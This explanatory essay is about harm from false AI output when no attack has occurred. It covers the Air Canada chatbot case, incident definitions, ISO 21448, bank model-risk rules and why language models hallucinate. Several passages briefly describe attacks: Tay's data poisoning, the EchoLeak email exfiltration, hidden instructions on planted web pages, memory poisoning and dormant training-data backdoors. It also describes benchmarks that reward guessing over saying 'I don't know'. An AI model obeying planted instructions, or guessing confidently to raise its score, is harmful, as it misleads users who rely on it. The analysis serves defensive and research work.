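# Harm from AI Outputs Without a Security Compromise: How Hallucinated and Manipulative Output Shapes Human Decisions

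## What it means for AI to cause harm when nobody has broken in

People use answers, summaries, recommendations and drafts from artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide what to buy, which treatment to take or what to file in court. When this output is false, or steers people by bypassing their judgment, those who trust it can lose money or be physically harmed. This can happen without an attacker, while the system runs normally and the security logs show nothing unusual. Security specialists and international bodies have each had to name such events, but they have not agreed on a term.

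### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In one widely reported case, a chatbot's wrong answer led to a dispute over a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers at a reduced rate after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline ruled out requests made after travel. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

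Relying on the reply, Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight home. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the first day, and a representative said the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. The evidence does not show whether they discussed applying for the fare after travelling. Moffatt applied on 17 November, within the 90 days, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

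Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat.

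The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things: that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The argument turned mostly on the third and fourth. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why one page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what it took Moffatt to have paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and fees. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision's sums contain two ten-dollar slips, both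 to the passenger's disadvantage.)

A chatbot is a program that replies to people's messages. Many chatbots now run on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes its reply by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Others select from replies that a person wrote in advance. The literature often cites Air Canada's chatbot as an example of one that runs on a language model. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists the case first among its examples and describes the error as a hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or unsupported by its sources.

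That description is probably mistaken. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available", and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility that it was a simple script that had gone out of date. The case is therefore weak evidence about language models, but it is still a good example of the wider pattern. Whether or not the chatbot used a language model, the company's automated reply was false, nothing about it looked false, and Moffatt spent money because of it.

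### How security work defines an incident

A security team would have found little to investigate here. Such teams look for compromise, which means unauthorised access to a system or an unauthorised change to its model, data or instructions. They usually judge whether something is an incident by its effect on three properties of information and the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means only the right people can see the information, integrity means nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means it is there when people need it. The definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which OWASP quotes in its guide, covers any occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises one of these properties, as well as violations of security policies or acceptable use policies.

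Other examples in the guide fit this test well. Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. It would have let an attacker extract private data by sending a specially written email, a clear threat to confidentiality. MathGPT was a prototype that turned mathematics problems into computer code and ran the code. Researchers got it to reveal a secret access key, and could also have exhausted its resources and made it unavailable.

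Microsoft's Tay is a borderline case. This experimental chatbot, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the people who wrote to it, and hostile users fed it extremist messages until it posted hateful ones of its own. Nobody breached Microsoft's servers, and the users went through a channel the company had left open to everyone. OWASP still classes the episode as data poisoning, which seems right because the users deliberately changed how the system behaved.

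In Moffatt's case, nobody saw private information that they should not have seen. The website and the chatbot were available, and the harm depended on that. Integrity, in the security sense, fails when somebody tampers with a system or its data, and neither side suggested that anyone had tampered with the chatbot. A false statement of company policy could be said to lack integrity, but only in the everyday sense of the word. The last part of the NIST definition does not apply either, because a customer who asks a customer-service chatbot about fares violates no policy.

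A finding that harm occurred "without explicit compromise" is always provisional, because it means only that nobody has found a sign of compromise. An attacker who poisons a system's data may produce what looks like an ordinary wrong answer. Moffatt's case is fairly clear because the airline treated the misleading words as its own text to correct.

### Definitions that start from the harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, begins at the other end, with the damage. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give its definition. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

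- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition does not mention an attacker. It also does not require a fault in the system, since it lists "use" as well as "malfunction" as a possible source of harm. The word "indirectly" means it can cover cases where a person reads the output and then causes the damage.

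In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short explanation of the two terms, distinguishes them by whether the harm is potential or actual. If Air Canada's chatbot was already giving its answer about refunds before November 2022, that answer was a hazard. It became part of an incident when a customer acted on it and lost money.

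A lost refund is not clearly one of the four harms, because the list does not mention consumers' money. The nearest entry is harm to property. The reporting framework by Perset and colleagues supports counting the refund there, since it includes "economic/property" among the types of harm that a person can report and economic losses among the ways to measure harm. The event must also involve an AI system. Although this is one of the most cited AI incidents, it might not qualify if the chatbot only retrieved sentences that an employee had written.

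The framework also has categories for how a system relates to the harm, and a reporter may select several at once. The system can be the direct cause, through a malfunction or an erroneous output. It can also be a contributing factor, or fail to act when it should. Indirect relationships include overreliance, such as when a physician accepts a wrong treatment recommended by a diagnostic tool, and human error, such as when an operator misreads a recommendation from a system that works as intended. Moffatt's case belongs under erroneous output. Overreliance fits it badly because Perset and colleagues describe it as a disregard of proper oversight, and the tribunal found that Moffatt had behaved reasonably.

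OWASP compares several definitions of an incident in its guide and judges the OECD's the most useful, because the usual security definitions concentrate on breaches, often by malicious actors, while an AI incident may arise from the system's own behaviour. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same system can give one customer a sound answer and the next a false one with no attacker present. OWASP presents the Air Canada case as an example, describing it as an AI failure and "not a traditional cyber-attack". The reasoning holds even if Air Canada is the wrong example. OWASP writes that fixing the problems in the Air Canada and Tay cases called for work on content and behaviour, whereas fixing MathGPT called for security controls, such as tighter limits on what the code could reach.

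The guide then adopts a broader definition than the OECD's for its own use, covering any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to outcomes that are unintended, harmful or "risk-elevating". This includes many hazards as well as incidents. The definition suits a security team that wants to hear about a false answer before anyone has acted on it, but counting incidents this way would produce very large numbers.

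### Four links: output, reader, decision, harm

Several steps separated the false sentence on Air Canada's website from the lost money. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "chain of harm" for the events that lead from a system's deployment to the damage. The study counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. When the harm depends on a person's decision, the chain has four links: the system produces an output, someone reads and believes it, that person makes a decision because of it, and the decision does damage. Breaking the chain at any point prevents or reduces the damage.

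The obvious place to break the chain is the output. Air Canada controlled both the chatbot's reply and the policy page, and a routine comparison of the two would have exposed the contradiction. For systems that run on language models, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recommends retrieving relevant passages from trusted documents while the system composes an answer, and checking important outputs automatically. These measures help, but Hoffmann expects some failures to remain even under strong regulation and rigorous standards, so the other three links also matter.

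The information shown alongside an output also affects whether a reader catches an error. Air Canada's reply included a link to the correct rule, and the airline relied on this in its defence. The link offered little protection because readers open a link when an answer seems doubtful or incomplete, and this answer seemed neither, since it gave a deadline and named the form. If the chat window had displayed the policy text itself, Moffatt could have seen the contradiction before paying. OWASP suggests labelling AI-generated content and telling users about the limits of its reliability. This is easier to do but probably less effective, because a general warning does not show which sentence is wrong.

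There were two more chances to catch the error. The first came on the day of the first booking, when Moffatt spoke by phone with an airline employee about this fare. The call was an opportunity for verification, which means checking an output against a source other than the system that produced it, but as far as the evidence shows, they discussed only the price. The second chance came in the five days before Moffatt bought the return ticket, relying on the same reply. A correction in that time would have spared Moffatt the second full fare.

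Inside an organisation, this third link is often a human reviewer, who may not break the chain. Hoffmann recounts how the testing company ETS used voice recognition software to detect people who had sent someone else to take the English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom needed for a visa. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have made everyone doubt the software. The reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations on the basis of the results.

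Even after a bad decision, someone can often limit or undo the harm. When Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, Air Canada could have honoured its chatbot's answer for roughly what the tribunal later awarded in damages, and Moffatt would have lost nothing. In other cases, harm builds up while complaints go unresolved. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set the hours of home care for people with disabilities and made errors for more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann recommends that the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use with its staff or customers, run complaint procedures with human review.

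A refund helps only the customer who complains, and correcting the reply protects only people who ask later. Neither helps people who already received the wrong answer and did not complain. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had no reason to consider whether other passengers had read the same reply and booked because of it, and nothing in its decision suggests that the airline tried to find out.

### A quality problem or a security problem

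People who work on AI risk disagree about whether false output is a security problem. The argument for treating it as a quality problem is that security remedies such as access controls and intrusion detection do nothing to make a sentence true. Hoffmann separates intentional harm, which includes attacks and misuse, from unintentional harm, which includes AI failures, failures of human oversight and what the study calls integration harm. Integration harm occurs when a working system does damage because someone has put it in the wrong setting. Hoffmann writes that security practices may ease misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm, while performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures. AI failure is also the most prominent of these mechanisms in the AI Incident Database, the public collection of cases the study uses.

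OWASP calls misinformation "a core vulnerability" of applications built on language models, and gives two scenarios. In one, a coding assistant keeps recommending software packages that do not exist. Attackers learn which names it tends to invent, publish malicious packages under those names, and wait for developers to install them. In the other, a company offers a medical diagnosis chatbot that is not accurate enough, and patients are harmed and successfully sue. OWASP says this second case needs no active attacker, but still describes it as a breakdown of "safety and security".

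The package scenario is a much stronger argument than the medical one for making false output the security team's responsibility. In the package scenario, false output gives attackers a way into a system, and a security team that ignored it would be neglecting its job. The medical scenario shows that false output can be expensive and dangerous, but it doesn't show why the security team should own the problem, unless every expensive or dangerous mistake is a security matter.

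OWASP's ranking now treats false output as a more serious risk. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the main security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). Misinformation was ninth in the 2025 edition, and two reports on the August 2026 edition, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), put it seventh. OWASP's page for the new edition (2026) announces updated rankings and research grounded in thousands of real incidents but does not list the order. In OWASP's September press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity places excessive agency, the risk of letting a model do too much on its own, third, which matches both reports.

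The move came from a change of method. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, but Invicti explains that this time their vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, the widest gap for any entry. Prompt injection, in which an input changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, ranked first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP attributes the low count to hard work by defenders, which keeps successful attacks out of public databases.

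The new edition also takes a broader view of where false output does damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it defines misinformation as output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or the action of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). Invicti, a security vendor, quotes the document's warning that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" and concludes that practitioners underestimate the risk because they still picture a user reading a chat window.

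Part of the gap may come from how the incidents were collected and how voters classified misinformation. According to ReversingLabs (2026), the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The harms database includes cases whether or not anyone attacked anything, so false output is bound to be common in it. The voters were ranking security risks, and some may have placed misinformation low because they don't consider it a security problem. In that case, the gap reflects disagreement about categories as well as any failure to recognize the danger. Harm databases are also skewed. Hoffmann cautions that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists and so overrepresents cases that attract attention. The rise to seventh place is reasonable evidence that false output often does damage, but weaker evidence of how often it does so compared with attacks that never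 become public.

The category matters in practice because it determines who responds. OWASP wrote its incident guide for security practitioners and listed Air Canada first among its examples, but the guide's chapters on particular kinds of event cover attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. A security team handling a case like Moffatt's would find a matching example in the opening pages and general advice on preparation and reporting, but no chapter on incidents without an attacker.

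## What "working as designed" means

When a chatbot gives a false answer and investigators find no attacker, they often conclude that the chatbot was working as designed. They may mean that the software ran without a fault, that the model's behavior resulted from its training, or that the system did what its deployer wanted. A false answer can meet some of these descriptions but not others.

### One answer, three meanings

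Suppose an electronics shop accepts laptop returns within 30 days only if the box is still sealed. The shop puts a language-model chatbot on its website without giving it this policy. A customer asks whether an opened laptop can be returned, and the chatbot says it can, within 30 days. The customer buys one, opens it, dislikes it and cannot return it.

The software ran without a fault. The website passed the question to the model, the model wrote a reply, and the website displayed it two seconds later. The logs contain no errors, so an engineer who looks only at them will report that the system is healthy.

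The model also behaved as its training made it behave. Many shops in its training text take back opened goods, and it produced a likely answer to a question about returns. This is a weak standard, because any model that nobody has altered since training meets it, whatever it writes. A model can meet it even after an attack, because if somebody slipped false documents into the training data, the false answers that follow still result from its training.

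The system failed only in the sense that the shop wanted customers to hear its own policy, and they did not.

A system can harm people even when it works as designed in all three senses. Hoffmann describes a scheduling algorithm that Starbucks used to match employees' shifts to predicted store traffic. As far as Hoffmann's account shows, the software ran properly and did the job the company had bought it for. Workers' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause them hardship, and classifies the case as integration harm. A deployer's satisfaction with a system is therefore poor evidence that it is safe for anyone else.

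### Road vehicles: hazards without a fault

Car engineers had to deal with harm from working systems before chatbots became common, and they address it in a separate standard from the one for malfunctions. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, such as a camera that works exactly as built but can't pick out lane markings on a wet road in low sun. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of software that plans a car's path, describes the two standards as distinct and complementary, and a self-driving system needs both.

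SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk due to such insufficiencies. The insufficiency can be in the specification, for instance when the engineers never said what the car should do on a road without markings, or in performance, when a component can't do its job well enough. It may stay hidden until particular circumstances expose it. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, describes these "triggering conditions" as specific conditions of a driving scenario that set off a reaction by the system, possibly leading to a hazardous event. In the camera example, the low sun is the triggering condition.

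The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone while the car steers itself. It excludes cybersecurity threats, the faults that ISO 26262 covers, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese technical vocabulary, gives a similar definition of safety that applies beyond cars, under which a system must avoid intolerable harm in both its intended use and foreseeable misuse.

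ISO 21448 does not apply to chatbots, but its categories fit the shop's case well. Nobody specified that the chatbot should state only the shop's own returns policy, which is an insufficiency of specification. The model can't reliably distinguish the shop's rule from a common one, which is an insufficiency of performance. The triggering condition was the customer's question about an opened box. It would be odd to call that misuse, since the chatbot was meant to answer such questions.

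The standard's methods are harder to carry over than its categories. According to ASAM, engineers following the standard need to show that the car drives safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Roads vary enough to make this hard. A shop's customers can type anything, and a small change of wording can change the answer, so the shop would struggle to show that few dangerous questions remain untested.

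### Banks: an accurate model in the wrong place

Bank regulators in the United States approached the problem by looking at how models are used. Banks rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they might lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of these models, numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

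The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. Part of the risk is inherent in the model and grows with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. The rest depends on how heavily the bank's business decisions rely on the output and how important the model's purpose is. Checking the model alone is therefore not enough. The agencies write that even "a fundamentally sound model producing accurate outputs" can carry high risk if somebody misapplies or misuses it.

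If a bank sets credit limits for new restaurants using a model that accurately predicts which homeowners will repay their mortgages, the limits will look precise but mean very little. The model has not changed, and it would still test as accurate on mortgages. When a bank wants to extend a model beyond its original application, the agencies suggest further analysis of the new use and a review of the existing controls. This assumes the bank has a record of the uses it originally approved.

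A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces new text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". These are the systems most likely to produce misleading sentences. Even without the footnote, the guidance would fit a customer-service chatbot badly, since it defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

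The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

*Super Intelligence*, a framework that the OCC (2026) issued to its bank examiners on 4 November, is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The title is the US government's new name for AI, taken from an executive order, and the framework covers ordinary systems. Its main principle is that a bank could tighten its controls as the potential consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse" grow, however simple or advanced the technology. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework gives examiners a list of things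 to consider but, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, sets no enforceable requirements for banks.

### Where compromise begins

The car standard leaves cybersecurity threats to others, which only works if people can tell an attack from an insufficiency, and that is sometimes hard with AI systems. Since compromise means unauthorised access or change, the test is who changed what and whether they had the authority, regardless of how false or harmful the output was.

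Hostile users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hateful messages. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, says Microsoft hoped that Tay would learn from its conversations and become smarter. Tay did learn from them, so in that sense it was working as designed.

The episode still counts as compromise on the usual account of what happened. PromptRiskDB reproduces that account from a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Users coordinated to deface Tay. They exploited a "repeat after me" command and kept feeding the bot offensive language until its dataset was skewed towards it. Tay then began to use that language with people who had done nothing to provoke it. The change was unauthorised because Microsoft had invited users to chat, and by chatting to supply data, but not to spoil the data on purpose.

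The verdict would be different if Tay had only repeated what people told it to repeat. That would be misuse, since the system would have stayed the same for the next user. Microsoft did not make clear at the time whether this was the case. PCWorld reported that the company's Peter Lee called the episode a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" without explaining how it worked, and that many people believed the repeat command also taught Tay the phrases.

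Under this definition, whether Tay was compromised depends on its users' purpose, which isn't always clear from a log of messages. If ordinary users had sworn a lot, Tay might have started using similar language without any compromise, and Microsoft would have had much the same problem to fix.

A planted web page is even harder to classify. Many chatbots search the web and give the model the pages they find along with the user's question. Suppose an outsider publishes a page with a false telephone number for the electronics shop, and the chatbot finds it and passes the number on. The deception is deliberate, but the system has not been compromised, because the outsider wrote on their own website and the chatbot read a public page, as the chatbot's owner intended. Hoffmann classes a similar case as misuse of a search system, not an attack on it. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable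 ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and because no such product exists, Google's image search had nothing else to show and put the pictures at the top.

It becomes compromise if the page contains instructions to the model, such as a hidden line telling it to recommend a particular seller, and the model follows them. The outsider has then changed the system's instructions without authorization. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes a lasting version, in which an adversary gets an agent to store instructions or preferences in its memory that affect later answers. It is also compromise if the shop automatically copies web pages into its knowledge base, the collection of documents from which the chatbot answers, and someone exploits this to plant a false document. The outsider has then changed the system's data, much as Tay's users did. A false fact can be hard to distinguish from an instruction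 because the model receives both as text, and a sentence such as "Customers should always call this number" could be either.

An out-of-date policy document is the easiest case. Suppose the shop does give its chatbot the returns policy, then shortens the period from 30 days to 14 and forgets to replace the file. The chatbot finds the right document, quotes it correctly and misinforms every customer who asks. This is not a compromise, because the shop put the document there itself and nobody has changed it since. McMillan suspected something similar at Air Canada. SR 26-2 doesn't apply to such a chatbot, but the shop could still use its monitoring advice, which is to check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or the relevance of the data change. The shop's case would be a compromise only if somebody without authority had restored the old file or blocked the new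 one.

Finally, suppose the shop's owner instructs the chatbot to say that opened laptops can never be returned, although the law or the shop's terms allow it. This isn't compromise either, because the owner has authority over the instructions. Of the four cases, it is the only one in which the system plainly works as designed in all three senses, and the one in which the deployer behaves worst. If the shop built the system for this purpose, the case falls under what Hoffmann calls harm by design, as do allegations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products. If the shop rents a general-purpose model whose developer didn't intend this use, Hoffmann's category of misuse fits better. If a resentful employee added the same instruction without permission, it would be compromise, even though the customer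 would see the same words.

### Finding no compromise and proving there was none

An investigator can't classify a case from the output alone, because identical outputs can have very different causes. If a search finds no compromise, the strength of that evidence depends on what the search could have detected.

Attackers who poison training data can embed weaknesses that "may not be easily detectable", according to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, and that stay dormant until a particular input activates them. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* adds that the change in a generative model's behaviour may be limited to targeted topics, concepts or facts. A chatbot poisoned this way could answer thousands of questions correctly and be wrong about one company's products, and a customer would take that for a hallucination. The poisoned data may also arrive through a supplier before the deployer has installed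 anything, in which case the deployer's own access logs would show no intrusion and could not rule out poisoning.

How much a clean result lowers the suspicion of an attack depends on how many attacks the checks would catch. Suppose investigators at the shop initially think there is a 5% chance that an attack caused the wrong answer, and their checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks would catch 95% of such attacks, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.3%. If they would catch only 40%, the remaining chance is 0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95), or about 3%. Investigators could truthfully report that they found no compromise in either case, although they would have learned little from the weaker checks.

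Starting with little suspicion of an attack is usually reasonable. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled cases from the AI Incident Database to AI failure, and reports that most attacks in the database took place in experiments and harmed nobody. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an attack that nobody noticed would be recorded as a failure, if at all. It is sensible to treat a wrong answer as an ordinary error until something suggests otherwise, and to say which checks for an attack support that conclusion. For example, "The model, instructions and documents match the versions we approved in March" is much more informative than "no compromise".

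### Whether the phrase excuses the maker

Critics can object that "working as designed" understates the maker's responsibility. If a design predictably misleads people, the design is defective, and saying that the system followed it admits fault more than it excuses the maker. The shop connected a chatbot to its website without giving it the returns policy, then invited customers to ask about returns, so the chatbot was bound to give a wrong answer eventually.

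Accidents with partly automated cars strengthen the objection. Hoffmann reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, found many crashes in which the car handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The handover may have worked exactly as designed, but no driver could have responded in time. The regulator concluded that manufacturers' inappropriate design choices were at least partly to blame for drivers' inattention. Hoffmann also says many AI incidents fall between accident and intent because developers or deployers neglected to consider the consequences or recklessly disregarded easily foreseeable harm.

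"Working as designed" describes the cause of a harm and doesn't assign blame. ISO 21448 depends on this distinction. A car can be free of faults and still unreasonably dangerous, and the engineers who use the standard treat that danger as a problem for them to solve. A company can also be responsible whether or not there was an attack. Lee called the Tay episode an attack and, in the same statement, took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Air Canada lost a case that involved no attacker. The law has separate tests for whether a particular design is at fault.

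The reply defines the phrase correctly, but the critics are right about how people use it. Software companies close complaints with "works as designed" when they don't intend to change anything, so customers reasonably take it as a refusal. The phrase is also easy to abuse because it has three meanings, and a company can show that its software ran without a fault and let the public assume the other two are also true. The shop could avoid this by saying separately that the software ran normally, that the model gave a common answer instead of the shop's own, and that nobody had supplied the policy.

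## Hallucination: why a sound system states falsehoods

When the electronics shop's chatbot invented a returns policy, nobody had attacked it and its software was running normally. Language models produce plausible falsehoods like this often enough that researchers have studied the causes in detail. The explanation is partly mathematical and involves both how developers train the models and how they test them.

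### Two kinds of error, and lying

An answer can be false about the world, or it can misreport a document that somebody supplied with the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, draw a similar line. They use "extrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the training data or external reality, and "intrinsic" for those that contradict the user's prompt. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was right there in the question. Developers also test for the two errors separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations" as distinct failures. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on how it tested a model.)

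An answer can be false even when it draws on a real source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries for search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. An answer can also misstate its source and still be true. If a chatbot summarises an old returns policy of 30 days and writes "14 days", which happens to be the current rule, the customer gets the right information from a bad summary.

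Neither error is a lie in the ordinary sense, which means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone. Shao argues that AI systems have no such intent and lack the awareness to recognise a hallucination. The claim about awareness is less settled, because Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is correct, though a signal of doubt is not an intention to deceive. People can lie through a chatbot that follows its instructions faithfully, as the shop owner does by telling it to deny customers refunds they are entitled to.

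### How true training text leads to false statements

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text how probable any piece of text is, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to make it more useful and accurate.

Falsehoods in the training text contribute to hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

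They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are picked at random from the plausible false ones. Any base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements, and as "false" otherwise.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above the cut-off, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model writes. Now suppose it wrongly rejects some true statements. It has given them too little probability, and since its probabilities must add up to 1, the missing share has to go somewhere else. Most of it goes to false statements, because there are so many more of them. Each kind of statement makes up only half of the test, so accepting a tenth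 of the false ones adds just a twentieth to the test's error rate. This is where the factor of two in the result comes from:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The ratio in brackets is tiny for something like a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur, just as it rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. δ is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that lie above the cut-off. Ordinary pretraining makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

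A base model will write falsehoods wherever it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. It can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that also apply to sentences it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training text never gave someone's birthday, the model can't infer it from the rest of the text.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors need not involve the birthdays seen once, whose share indicates how many similar facts the text left out. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.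 When asked for a missing birthday, a base model states a date because it imitates text in which people usually state one.

The exact bound subtracts small corrections. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the error rate in this example is guaranteed to be at least about 18%. The proof also assumes that facts are completely arbitrary and that each can be written in only one way. These assumptions fit birthdays much better than medicine or law.

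Chatbots' behavior is consistent with this account. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many texts mention it. Shao also cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, much less than earlier studies had found. Shao treats this as scattered evidence, however. The shop's returns policy is more like Kalai's birthday, since it may appear on one web page or none.

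Some hallucinations have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds because it processes text in chunks of several letters, such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D. Reasoning helped with the count, where more facts would not have, but even better reasoning would not have supplied Kalai's birthday.

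### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and it does reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that it can't eliminate them while developers compete on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

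Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six more right and scores 76. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard despite giving 24 false answers.

The remedy they propose is to write the price of an error into the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1−*t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.)

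If a model is 60% confident in a guess, the guess has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 at this threshold, so the model does better to abstain. When errors carry no penalty, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6, which the model would forfeit by abstaining.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | guess |
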